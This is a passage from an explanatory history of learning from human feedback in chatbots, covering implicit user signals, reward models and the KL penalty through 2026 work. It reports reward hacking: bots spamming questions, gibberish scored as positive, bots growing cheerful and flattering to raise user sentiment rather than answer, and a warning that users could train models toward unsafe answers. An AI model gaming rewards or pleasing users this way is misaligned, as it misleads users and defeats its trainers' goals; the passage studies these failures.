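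For the test with people, the researchers first trained the bot on 1,000 film questions with known answers. It then answered 10,000 more, and crowd workers commented on its answers. The table shows its accuracy on new questions.

| Method | No rewards | A reward for every correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based imitation | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| Forward prediction | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| Both | 43.1% | 44.1% |

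The comments were much more useful than the rewards. Comments alone raised accuracy from 33.3% to 43.1%, and rewarding every correct answer added only one more percentage point. The bot did about as well as one trained on 5,000 questions with answers. Much of the benefit probably came from comments that included the answer. With simulated comments and no rewards, the combined method reached 38.2% when comments only indicated whether the bot was right, and 47.3% when they corrected its mistakes.

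Only the comments were human feedback, since the researchers computed the rewards from known answers. The workers could also see the correct answers, so their comments conveyed information more than preferences. The study had two parts of RLHF, human feedback on the bot's own outputs and, in simulation, reinforcement learning. It had no reward model, no pretrained generator and no constraint on how far the bot could drift from its starting model.

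Li and colleagues also tested how often the bot needed to be updated. In simulation, the bot learned about as well from large batches of answers as it did when updated after every answer. Batches are far easier to organise, because hundreds of people can comment on the same version of the bot at once. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI collected judgments continuously while their summarisation models trained. They report that a bug in any part of that system stopped all of it, and that they often identified careless labellers only after using their data. They therefore planned to collect judgments in batches in future, and cited Li and colleagues for a similar conclusion in a restricted dialogue setting.

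### Two alternatives from 2019

Two papers from early 2019 used human feedback on chatbots without reinforcement learning. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019), Hancock, Bordes and colleagues built a chatbot that estimates from a user's messages whether the user is satisfied. If the user seems dissatisfied, it apologises, asks what it should have said, and learns to predict the user's answer. If the user seems satisfied, it learns to imitate the user's messages. It picks its replies from 127,712 stored ones. Adding 60,000 examples of each kind to a small set of human conversations raised its accuracy at picking the right reply out of 20 from 30.3% to 39.7%. With the largest set of human conversations, the gain was only 1.6 points. Training the chatbot on its own replies lowered accuracy to 22.7%, even when it used only those that seemed to satisfy users. The satisfaction estimator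 learned from human ratings, as a reward model does, but the chatbot used it only to decide when to ask for feedback and which examples to keep.

Yi, Goel and colleagues (2019) came closer to RLHF in *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators*, because their chatbot wrote its replies one word at a time from a vocabulary of 30,000. For each reply in about 15,000 Alexa conversations, crowd workers answered four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply was on topic and whether it was interesting. The researchers trained a reward model on these answers, then fine-tuned the chatbot to raise the predicted scores while continuing to train it on logged replies, which limited drift.

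The chatbot could be trained without reinforcement learning because it passed the reward model its probabilities for every word instead of a finished sentence. If it gave "yes" and "no" equal probability, the reward model received the average of the two words' vectors. This let the gradient flow from the score back into the chatbot, as in ordinary training, but the reward model had to score blends of words that no person had judged.

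Human raters noticed little difference after fine-tuning. On a five-point scale, average engagement rose from 1.80 to 1.87 and coherence from 2.34 to 2.36. Using the reward model's scores to choose between 15 candidate replies raised engagement to 2.16, and combining this with fine-tuning raised it to 2.31. But the researchers had trained the selection program to favour replies with high BLEU scores, so the gain did not come from human judgments alone. Those judgments were also of replies by other teams' chatbots, so the reward model was never trained on ratings of the chatbot it was scoring.

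## The MIT chatbots and the signals read from users' replies

In 2019 a group at the MIT Media Lab, including Natasha Jaques, Asma Ghandeharioun and Rosalind Picard, trained chatbots on signs of satisfaction in users' messages, much as Gašić and colleagues had proposed for telephone systems. They put more than 40 chatbots on a public website and logged 14,232 pairs of user input and reply. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, they computed rewards from these conversations, used Q-learning with a KL penalty to train new chatbots on the log, and put the new chatbots online for other people to talk to and rate.

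The chatbots were recurrent networks with fewer than 100 million parameters. They were trained on film dialogue or on a Reddit forum for casual conversation, and they took only the last few messages into account. People rated them poorly even before reinforcement learning. In one study of 12 of the bots, average quality ratings ranged from 2.0 to 2.9 out of 7.

### Judging a chatbot by talking to it

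That study was a companion paper from June 2019, *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, by Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues. They argued that the usual way of testing chatbots, showing people a fixed piece of dialogue and one reply to it, hides the most common faults. One of their bots answered "you're weird" with "i'm sorry", which looks sensible on its own. In a live conversation, the same bot apologised repeatedly and told a sad user that it didn't want to know.

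They therefore had people chat with each bot for at least three turns, then rate its quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy on seven-point scales. The 565 ratings showed a significant advantage for bots with extra training in tracking emotion and meaning. The traditional test gave much less clear results. About a third of its comparisons ended in a tie, and the raters' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.18 for the film bots and 0.12 for the Reddit bots.

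Live ratings are expensive, so the researchers also looked for an automatic substitute. They had each bot talk to itself for ten turns, 100 times over, and scored the conversations with a formula:

M = λ₁M₁ + λ₂M₂ + … + M₀

Each Mᵢ measures one feature of the conversation, such as positive sentiment or the number of questions. For each bot, the researchers fitted the weights λᵢ to human ratings of the other bots, so a bot's own ratings didn't influence its score. The scores correlated with people's ratings of quality at more than 0.7, compared with less than 0.5 for earlier metrics. With only 12 bots, a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.2 to 0.9.

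This formula was in effect a small reward model, since its weights came from human judgments, but the MIT group used it only for evaluation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warned against training a bot directly on its self-play score, and suggested that anyone using the formula as a reward should compute it on conversations with a different bot. For reinforcement learning, the group instead used the features themselves as rewards, which meant deciding by hand what counts as a good conversation.

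### Why the researchers didn't rely on buttons

The website had arrows beside each reply for voting it up or down. In the 2020 follow-up, Jaques and colleagues reported that users voted too rarely for a good training signal, even though the instructions encouraged it. The researchers considered it unnatural and cumbersome to ask people for ratings mid-conversation. A user's next message takes no extra effort to collect, and nearly every reply gets one.

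There was some evidence that users' replies reflect how well a conversation is going. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the 100 highest-rated conversations with the 100 lowest-rated and found that users typed more words and expressed more positive sentiment in the highest-rated ones. Many users also left soon after writing something negative.

The 2019 experiments tested seven signals, several of which came from psychological research on what makes people like each other.

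**Sentiment.** DeepMoji, a model trained on tweets to predict which emoji goes with a text, gives a probability pₖ for each of 64 emojis. The researchers assigned each emoji a weight wₖ, higher for happy ones and lower for angry or sad ones, and the reward is Σₖ wₖpₖ. For example, if a user's message gets 0.5 for a smile with weight 1, 0.3 for a neutral face with weight 0, and 0.2 for an angry face with weight −1, the reward is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

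**Improving sentiment.** This reward depends on whether the user's happiest message came after the unhappiest one.

One reward is the number of words the user types in reply. This assumes that interested people write more, but angry people may write a lot too.

The reward for conversation length gives the reply at turn n of an N-turn conversation a value of γ^(N−n) · N. With the discount γ set to 0.5, as in the 2020 experiments, the ninth turn of a ten-turn conversation gets 5, the eighth 2.5, and the first 0.02. Nearly all the credit therefore goes to the replies just before the user left, although one of them may have been the reason for leaving. Most users were paid crowd workers who had to complete a minimum number of turns, so a long conversation didn't necessarily mean they were enjoying it.

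The program measures laughter by counting strings such as "ha" and "lol" in the user's reply. This count doesn't distinguish laughter at a joke from laughter at the bot.

**Similarity of meaning.** Another network converts the user's message and the bot's reply into vectors of 4,096 numbers each. The closer the two vectors are in direction, the higher the reward. This is meant to keep the bot on topic.

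**Questions.** The bot earns 0.5 for using a question word such as "what" or "why", and another 0.5 for a question mark.

The question reward depends only on what the bot says, so it is easy to exploit. A bot could earn the maximum by answering every message with "what?". One trained without a KL penalty came close, producing long strings of questions such as "where did you say to me?". *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem in an agent trained with simulated users on tasks that sometimes required follow-up questions. The agent began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations, and its developers had to add a penalty for them.

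None of these rewards came from a model trained on people's judgments of the bots. DeepMoji was trained to predict which emojis go with tweets, and the researchers decided which emojis should count as approval. This is the main difference from the Heidelberg and OpenAI reward models, which learned from judgments of the outputs themselves. A hand-written reward needs no labelled data, but if its author is wrong about what people like, more conversations won't correct the mistake.

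### Which reward produced the best chatbot

The researchers compared the rewards by training a separate bot on each, including the button votes. Crowd workers chatted with the bots and rated them on the same five scales, so a bot's total can range from 5 to 35. Across all its tests, the 2019 paper used 718 ratings from 90 workers. The 2020 paper reprints this comparison and adds a new one that uses a different version of the chatbot and a larger log. The table gives the total ratings with their 95% margins of error.

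| Reward | 2019 comparison | 2020 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| User's sentiment | 15.40 ± 1.49 | 14.40 ± 2.25 |
| Questions asked by the bot | 14.71 ± 1.63 | 14.05 ± 2.14 |
| Words typed by the user | 13.70 ± 1.44 | not tested |
| Improving sentiment | 13.60 ± 1.63 | not tested |
| Conversation length | 13.57 ± 1.84 | not tested |
| Button votes | 13.00 ± 1.65 | 14.53 ± 1.96 |
| User's laughter | 12.98 ± 1.60 | 14.28 ± 1.96 |
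| Similarity of meaning | 12.43 ± 1.75 | 12.85 ± 1.77 |
| Shared words | not tested | 14.60 ± 2.00 |
| Cheerfulness of the bot | not tested | 12.05 ± 1.91 |
| Little repetition by the bot | not tested | 15.48 ± 1.97 |
| No reinforcement learning | 18.59 ± 1.76 | 16.03 ± 1.93 |

In 2019, sentiment had the highest score of the eight rewards, 2.4 points ahead of the button votes. That gap is just statistically significant on its own, but the highest of eight scores is usually partly due to luck. With margins of error this wide, eight equally good bots would typically show a gap of about 2.3 points between best and worst by chance, and the actual gap was 3.0. This comparison assumes that the ratings are independent. If the same workers rated all eight bots, comparing each worker's own ratings would be more precise. The result is only weak evidence that sentiment is a better reward than the others,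 and it gives no evidence about how to rank the ones in the middle.

The 2020 comparison did not confirm the ranking. The bot trained on votes scored 0.13 points higher in total than the one trained on sentiment. Jaques and colleagues still concluded that implicit signals outperform manual votes, citing the scale for overall quality. The sentiment bot led there by 2.60 to 2.53, but the margins of error are about 0.5. The highest-rated reward, for avoiding repetition, doesn't use the user's reaction.

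The clearest result, in the last row, is that people in both comparisons gave the highest rating to the original chatbot, which had learned nothing from users' signals. In 2019 it scored more than 3 points above the next best, well outside the margin of error, though different workers may have rated it. The 2019 paper acknowledges in a footnote that reinforcement learning had not improved the quality ratings. In 2020 the researchers suggested that the log was too small, so the bots had settled on a narrow range of replies that had earned high rewards and repeated them too often. This is plausible, since the trained bots lost the most points for diversity.

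#### Choosing rewards with the help of votes

The 2020 log contained 46,061 pairs, or 45,179 after filtering. The researchers removed profanities so that the bots would not learn them, but this probably also removed some of the clearest signs of dissatisfaction.

They also put the votes to better use in selecting rewards. They computed 30 possible rewards and kept those that were higher for upvoted replies than for downvoted ones. Conversation length failed this test. The researchers chose the weights of the selected rewards by hand, after trying three sets and chatting with the resulting bots.

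The combined reward gave the user's sentiment and laughter a weight of 0.10 each, and the similarity between the bot's reply and the message it was answering a weight of 0.30. The remaining 0.50 rewarded the bot for asking questions, sounding cheerful and avoiding repetition. Users' reactions therefore made up only a fifth of the reward, although the paper presents the method as learning from them.

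### Learning to please

For a bot trained on users' happiness, making people sound happy may be easier than holding a good conversation. The MIT bots became more polite, cheerful and supportive, especially those trained on laughter. In one conversation, a user asked a trained bot what was up. The bot wished the user a great day, the user thanked it for being sweet, and the bot then said twice in one sentence how excited it was. The user's thanks would earn a high sentiment reward, even though the bot had only been polite and had not answered the question.

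The 2020 ratings show the same problem. The researchers measured how positively people reacted to each bot, in standard deviations from the average. A bot trained on the combined reward scored 0.25 and the original chatbot scored −0.04, yet people gave the trained bot a lower total rating, 11.30 compared with 16.03. Of the eight bots trained on a single reward, the one trained to sound cheerful got the most positive reactions and the lowest total rating. The paper gives no margins of error for the reactions, so the exact differences may not mean much. But the results suggest that a signal can correlate with good conversations in a log and still be a poor training target, because the bot learns to produce the signal in other ways.

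Jaques and colleagues made the reasonable defence that some applications need a bot to be positive and polite even if people find it less interesting. Excessive cheerfulness does little harm in small talk, but it is a greater problem in an assistant that people ask for facts and advice. When Meta trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions from users, Han and colleagues found that the most visible change was a more "positive and bubbly" tone. Their reward model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give a refusal a heart. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so they relied on a separate reward for safety.

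In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tested similar signals on a much larger scale. They used 3.1 million replies by Meta's chatbot BlenderBot and trained a classifier for each signal to predict which replies would produce it. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier chose one. The table shows how often crowd workers preferred the chosen reply to the original chatbot's, minus how often they preferred the original. It also gives the share of replies that a language model judged controversial or unfriendly.

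| Signal used to choose the reply | Net preference | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User writes a joyful message of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Unlike the MIT rewards, some of these signals produced replies that people preferred. One reason may be that the method only chose between replies the chatbot might have written anyway, so the chatbot couldn't drift towards strange or repetitive text. Rewarding any response from the user made the chatbot more provocative, perhaps because people tend to answer a provocation. Rewarding joy in users' replies made it less provocative, but Pang and colleagues warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy could also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's misfortunes.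 Every signal also led the chatbot to ask for information more often, although none rewarded questions directly.

### Learning from corrections

People mostly use today's assistants to get something done, and their follow-up messages contain more corrections than compliments. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify user messages from over a million conversations with ChatGPT. It found that 1.25% of the messages were praise and 26.5% were new attempts at the same request with feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint. After the fifth turn, such attempts made up 83% of messages. A reward for happy messages would miss most of this feedback.

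Some recent systems still use hand-written rules. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), words such as "incorrect" and "redo" in the user's next message lower the reward, and "thanks" and "continue" raise it. The system reduces the reward if the message seems unrelated to the previous one. A REINFORCE-style update then changes a stored profile of the user, not the language model, using each user's average reward as the baseline.

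A language model can also interpret the user's message and leave out doubtful cases. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a model scores the user's reaction from 0 (the answer was wrong) to 100 (exactly right), but gives no score to unclear reactions such as sarcasm, silence or thanks for the effort. The MIT sentiment reward would have treated polite thanks as success.

Jin and colleagues use corrections to create comparisons. A model rewrites its unsatisfactory answer in light of the user's complaint, and training then favours the new answer over the old one. This assumes that people correct an assistant in order to get an answer they like better. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which adapts a model to individual users without changing its weights, states the assumption as an inequality:

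E[R(new answer) − R(old answer) | the user gave feedback] > 0

where R is the user's satisfaction, which nobody can observe directly. The assumption only has to hold on average, since the model may misunderstand the feedback or the user may want something new. It is also more modest than what the MIT rewards assumed, because it says only which of two answers is probably better and doesn't require a cheerful message to mean a good answer.

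Jin and colleagues report encouraging results, but only some of them come from real users' corrections. Their best score on a general test of instruction-following, a win rate of 77.9%, came from a different method, in which a ready-made reward model ranked answers using a summary of each user's preferences. Rewriting raised accuracy on reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but in that experiment simulated users pointed out the mistakes.

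Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid a separate reward altogether. They show the model the user's follow-up message o and ask how likely it would have been to write its original answer y if it had known what the user would say. Each token yᵢ then gets its own score:

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)

where x is the conversation so far. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the assistant answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. If the token after "YES" had a probability of 0.6 before the complaint and has 0.06 after it, its score is log(0.06/0.6) = −2.3, and training makes it less likely. The word "YES" itself was fine and needs no such penalty. Unlike a single score for the whole answer, these scores show which word was wrong.

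The researchers trained several models on 14,000 real conversations that other researchers had selected for containing feedback. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, including a run on randomly chosen conversations.

| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General quality of answers | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following exact instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
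| Difficult mathematics and coding prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |

The gains are small, but they appear to come from the users' messages. Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate the assistant's answers in the selected conversations, and its score for general quality fell from 37.9 to 18.9, although imitation had helped at eBay. When a follow-up message has nothing to do with the answer before it, the token scores are close to zero, so the model learns little from that message.

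Kleine Buening and colleagues note that their method of learning from users' corrections can't distinguish helpful corrections from attempts to manipulate the model, so users who keep asking for misleading or unsafe answers could gradually train the model to please them by giving such answers.

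## The KL penalty that kept the MIT models close to their pretrained versions

The MIT chatbots could write plausible sentences before reinforcement learning, but plain Q-learning on the logged conversations destroyed this ability. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, a chatbot trained this way asked a question every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens. When a user thanked it, it answered "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting" and went on to ask "how do you work for you".

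The chatbot asked so many questions because it was rewarded for them, but nothing in the reward formula favoured long replies. The length and garbled wording probably came from offline Q-learning, which tends to overestimate the value of words it has no data on.

### Why Q-learning overestimates untested words

Q-learning estimates a value Q(s, a) for every word a that could follow the text s. The value is the total future reward that the chatbot can expect if it writes that word. Training repeatedly applies the update

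Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the text with the new word added (and with the user's answer, if the chatbot's reply is complete). The maximum covers all 20,000 words a′ that could come next. The discount γ, which the group set to 0.5, makes later rewards count for less.

The maximum causes the trouble. Suppose that all 20,000 words are equally good, and that the estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will then be about 0.4 too high. The update copies part of this error into the value of the preceding word, and later updates carry it further back. (The offline methods for translation don't take a maximum over possible next words, so they avoid this particular problem.)

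*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) called the underlying problem extrapolation error. A system that learns online tries the actions it overrates, gets less reward than it predicted and lowers its estimates, but a system that learns from a fixed log can't try them, so its errors remain. The experiments used a simulated hopping robot, which has far fewer options than a chatbot. In one test, two agents learned from the same million steps of data, and the one that hadn't chosen the actions did much worse in every trial. In another, an agent that learned from an expert's actions soon switched to actions it overrated and failed to learn the task.

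Fujimoto and colleagues proposed Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ), in which a model trained on the log generates actions similar to the logged ones, and the agent picks the one with the highest estimated value. The MIT group tested a version of this method but preferred a KL penalty, which Jaques had already used for another purpose.

### Sequence Tutor

In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve networks that wrote melodies and chemical formulas. They presented the work at a conference in Sydney in 2017. Four of the six authors, including Jaques, listed Google Brain as an affiliation. The other affiliations were MIT, the University of Cambridge, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the Université de Montréal. The penalty that OpenAI later adopted therefore came partly from an industrial laboratory.

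The method draws on KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises its reward while staying close to some earlier behaviour. Previous KL-control algorithms had compared the agent with its own last version or with random choice. Sequence Tutor compared it with a frozen copy of a network that had learned from data. In 2020 Jaques and colleagues also cited a related dialogue system from 2008, in which Henderson, Lemon and Georgila used supervised learning to keep conversations close to the training data.

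For the melodies, the researchers first trained a small network to predict the next note in 30,000 songs, but it often kept repeating the same note. They then wrote rewards based on a composition textbook, such as a penalty of 100 for each excessively repeated note. They knew these rules didn't fully describe good music, so they wanted the network to keep what it had learned from real songs.

The MIT researchers compared several ways of keeping their models close to the pretrained versions. The simplest added a bonus for notes to which the pretrained network gave high probability. A full KL penalty also rewards variety.

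| | Pretrained | Bonus for likely notes | Full KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessively repeated notes | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% |
| Notes belonging to a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% |
| Melodic leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% |

Listeners on Mechanical Turk made 192 comparisons and clearly preferred the new melodies to the pretrained network's, but there was no significant difference between the two methods in the table. A network that was trained further on the rules alone lost nearly everything it had learned from the songs. The pretrained network gave that network's notes an average probability of about 0.026, the same as it would give notes chosen at random from the 38 options.

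The results for molecules were more mixed. The network generated molecules as strings of characters, and a program rewarded strings that were chemically valid and had properties useful in a drug. The share of valid strings rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, and the molecules became easier to synthesise. But a broader measure of how much they resembled drugs fell from 0.678 to 0.417, even though the reward included it.

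The network had learned to write simple molecules with a lot of carbon, which scored well on the other measures. During development, the researchers had already added penalties to stop it from writing a single nitrogen atom or long chains of carbon. The KL penalty was little help against this way of exploiting the reward because it discourages outputs that are unlikely under the pretrained network. Carbon is very common in real molecules, so the pretrained network gave it a high probability.

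### The penalty word by word

The 2019 chatbots used the same objective as Sequence Tutor. Writing π for the chatbot in training and ρ for its pretrained version, training maximises

L(π) = E[r(τ)] / c − KL(π, ρ)

where τ is a sequence of words that the chatbot writes and r(τ) is its reward. A larger c makes the reward count for less and the penalty for more. The KL divergence is the average, over the chatbot's own sequences, of log π(τ) − log ρ(τ).

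Both models write one word at a time, so the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its words. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the objective becomes

L(π) = E[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ)/c + log ρ(aₜ | sₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) ]

where aₜ is the t-th word and sₜ is the text before it. The penalty has become two additional rewards for every word. The term log ρ is a bonus for likely words. It is close to zero for a word that the pretrained model would almost certainly have written, and strongly negative for an implausible one. The term −log π is a bonus for variety, which grows when the chatbot spreads its probability over many words. The group considered this important because chatbots often settle on a few dull replies.

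The KL penalty suits offline learning because it still works where the log has no data, which is where the value estimates are least reliable. The log contains very few of the sentences a chatbot could write, but the pretrained model can give a probability for any word in any context.

The group also tried a variant called Ψ-learning, which replaces the maximum in the Q-learning update with a soft average. It defines the value of a word as Ψ(s, a) = log ρ(a | s) + G(s, a), where G is the part that depends on reward. The soft average is log Σ exp Ψ(s′, a′), which equals log Σ ρ(a′ | s′) · exp G(s′, a′). Suppose that sensible words have a combined probability of 0.999 and a G of 1 each, while a nonsensical word has a probability of 0.001 and a badly overestimated G of 3. The maximum of G is 3, but the soft average is only 1.01, so the overestimate barely affects the update.

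The other safeguard uses dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network, usually only during training. The group ran the network that estimates future reward five times, with different parts switched off each time, and used the lowest estimate. The five estimates tend to agree on text that resembles the log and differ on unfamiliar text, so using the lowest mainly reduces the reward predicted for unfamiliar text. If the estimates range from 1.9 to 2.1, the chatbot uses 1.9, but if they range from 0.5 to 4, it uses 0.5. This method also needs less memory than the usual remedy of training several networks and taking the lowest of their estimates.

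### The same objective at OpenAI

Multiplying the MIT objective by c gives

c · L(π) = E[r(τ)] − c · KL(π, ρ)

This doesn't change which chatbot is best, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves their order the same. Ziegler and colleagues trained their language models on the modified reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

whose average is E[r] − β · KL(π, ρ). The two objectives are identical if β equals c.

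Suppose that the pretrained model writes a certain phrase with a probability of 0.001 and that training raises this to 0.2. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty subtracts 0.1 × log(0.2/0.001) ≈ 0.53 from the reward each time the model uses the phrase. Ziegler and colleagues also give a formula for the optimal policy, in which π(y | x) is proportional to ρ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Under this formula, 0.2 is the optimal probability if the phrase's reward is about 0.55 higher than that of everything else the model could write. OpenAI had scaled its reward model so that rewards for the pretrained model's outputs had a standard deviation of 1, which makes this difference about half a standard deviation.

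The MIT group set c to 2, while OpenAI used a β of 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. The rewards were on different scales, so the larger value doesn't mean that the MIT penalty was stronger. The MIT group also used a discount, which made later rewards and penalties count for less, while OpenAI used no discount and learned from fresh samples with PPO.

The two groups needed the penalty for similar reasons. MIT's estimate of future reward and OpenAI's reward model could both be badly wrong about text unlike their training data. When OpenAI removed the penalty in a test that rewarded positive sentiment, its model wrote gibberish such as "These These These sound flowed instantly", which an automatic classifier rated 99.97% likely to be positive. A bonus for variety alone did not help. Together with the melody results, this suggests that the penalty works mainly by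 rewarding likely words.

The penalty keeps text natural but doesn't make its content acceptable. A bug at OpenAI once flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The model continued to write natural language, but it learned to produce sexually explicit text whatever the prompt, because labellers were told to rate such text very low and the bug turned low ratings into high rewards. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem after it had finished.

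OpenAI credited the work of Jaques and others for the penalty, but later accounts sometimes omit that work. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, moves from control theory to Ziegler and colleagues without mentioning it. The paper also notes that setting the penalty's coefficient β to zero gives the objective of REINFORCE, which the Heidelberg group used.

### The live comparison

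The MIT group also tested each training method with live users. The table shows the chatbots' total ratings from the 2019 and 2020 papers, on the same five scales as before, with 95% margins of error.

| Method | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 11.91 ± 1.58 | 8.70 ± 0.97 |
| Q-learning with dropout | 11.07 ± 1.82 | 9.38 ± 1.31 |
| BCQ, adapted for words | 10.58 ± 1.55 | 10.17 ± 1.29 |
| KL penalty with Q-learning | 13.98 ± 1.81 | 12.18 ± 1.59 |
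| KL penalty with Ψ-learning | 14.67 ± 1.82 | 11.30 ± 1.63 |
| KL penalty with Ψ-learning and several pretrained models | 14.44 ± 1.96 | not tested |

(The 11.91 may be a misprint, since the five ratings printed beside it add up to 10.92.)

The chatbots with a KL penalty did significantly better than the others in both years. The evidence for the other refinements is weak. Ψ-learning was slightly ahead of Q-learning in 2019 and slightly behind in 2020, and dropout made little difference on its own. Replacing the single pretrained model with a weighted average of several, to get a more robust standard of comparison, didn't raise the total either.

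BCQ's poor result shouldn't count heavily against the method. The original was designed for robots with continuous movements, so the MIT group had to adapt it to choose between words. Their version sampled words from the pretrained model and picked the one with the highest estimated value, but nothing kept those estimates realistic, and people found the chatbot's replies the least fluent of all. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) introduced another version for discrete choices a few months later, and it outperformed all the earlier algorithms tested on several Atari games.

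The comparison also doesn't show that reinforcement learning improved the chatbots. In 2020, none of the trained chatbots matched the pretrained one's total of 16.03. A KL penalty pulls a chatbot back towards its pretrained version, so the KL models may have done better than the other trained chatbots because training had changed them less. By these ratings, a penalty strong enough to prevent any learning would have been best. All the trained chatbots in the 2019 comparison used the same c, so it can't show whether less learning would have helped.

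The researchers acknowledged that the 2019 models didn't beat the pretrained one on quality either, although they drew more positive reactions. They blamed the rewards, which they thought didn't fully capture what makes a good conversation. This explanation seems right, if incomplete, since the method raised the reward without producing gibberish.

### The penalty in 2025 and 2026

RLHF still typically includes a KL penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the penalty compares the policy with the supervised fine-tuned model. The reward model scores the finished response, while each token gets its own penalty, β · (log π − log ρ), as in the MIT chatbots.

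Many developers have dropped the KL penalty for models that learn to reason. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, argues that RLHF is meant to keep a model near its starting point, whereas a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from it. The penalty is also less necessary in DAPO because a program, rather than a reward model, scores each answer, returning 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. *UloRL* (2025) and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) adopted the same objective without a penalty.

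*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different kinds of tasks benefit from KL penalties of different strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

Removing the penalty has drawbacks, however. *CARE-RFT* (2026) found that models improved more on mathematics without the penalty, but that the penalty preserved their factual accuracy and the reliability of their confidence estimates. It attributes the smaller improvement with the penalty to the logarithm, which makes the penalty grow without limit for tokens to which the original model gave almost no probability, and these may include new ways of reasoning. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) also describes the penalty as an obstacle to large changes, but says that training without any constraint often leads to incoherent text. In a theoretical analysis, *How RL Reshapes LLM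 Reasoning* (2026) finds that a model trained without a penalty keeps only the correct strategies it used most at the start.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that when rewards were rare and came only at the end, GRPO got worse during training without a KL penalty. But those models were trained from scratch, so the penalty compared them with their own recent versions instead of a pretrained model.

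The usual penalty doesn't fully protect variety either. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that the penalty discourages a model from writing text that is unlikely under the reference model, but not from dropping good alternatives. If a chatbot always gives a reply that its pretrained version gave one time in ten, the divergence is only log 10 ≈ 2.3, compared with 20.7 for a one-in-a-billion reply. This may partly explain why the MIT chatbots became repetitive despite the bonus for variety.

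The penalty also may not reliably prevent a model from exploiting a flawed reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models on scores from a language model judge and tried penalties from 0.001 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, all of the models exploited the first one to a similar degree, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' 2023 findings. Updating the reference model may work better. In RLHF experiments, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) got better results by periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy than by using a fixed penalty or one that weakened over time.

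Calculating the KL penalty exactly requires the probability of every word in the vocabulary at every position, so most programs estimate the divergence from the word that the model wrote. The simplest estimate is log(π/ρ), which is right on average but can be negative for a single word. If the policy gives a word a probability of 0.1 and the reference gives it 0.2, the estimate is −0.69. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), OpenAI used this estimate for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, while the model that introduced GRPO used ρ/π − 1 + log(π/ρ). That formula gives 0.31 for the same word and is never negative.

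Both estimates are correct on average, but their gradients can differ. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that adding the newer estimate directly to the training loss, as is common with GRPO, produces biased gradients and worse-performing models. Subtracting the simple estimate from the reward, as OpenAI did in 2019, worked best on problems like those in training. DeepSeek kept the newer estimate for V3.2 but added a correction that removes the bias.

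Some developers now use the divergence as the whole objective. In on-policy distillation, a model writes its own answers and learns to match the word probabilities of a stronger teacher model. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to maximising a reward of log p − log π for each word, where p is the teacher's probability. These are the two bonuses from the MIT objective, with a teacher in place of the pretrained model and no other reward. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 uses this method and computes the divergence over the full vocabulary, because estimates from single words made training unstable.

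## OpenAI's 2019 method compared part by part

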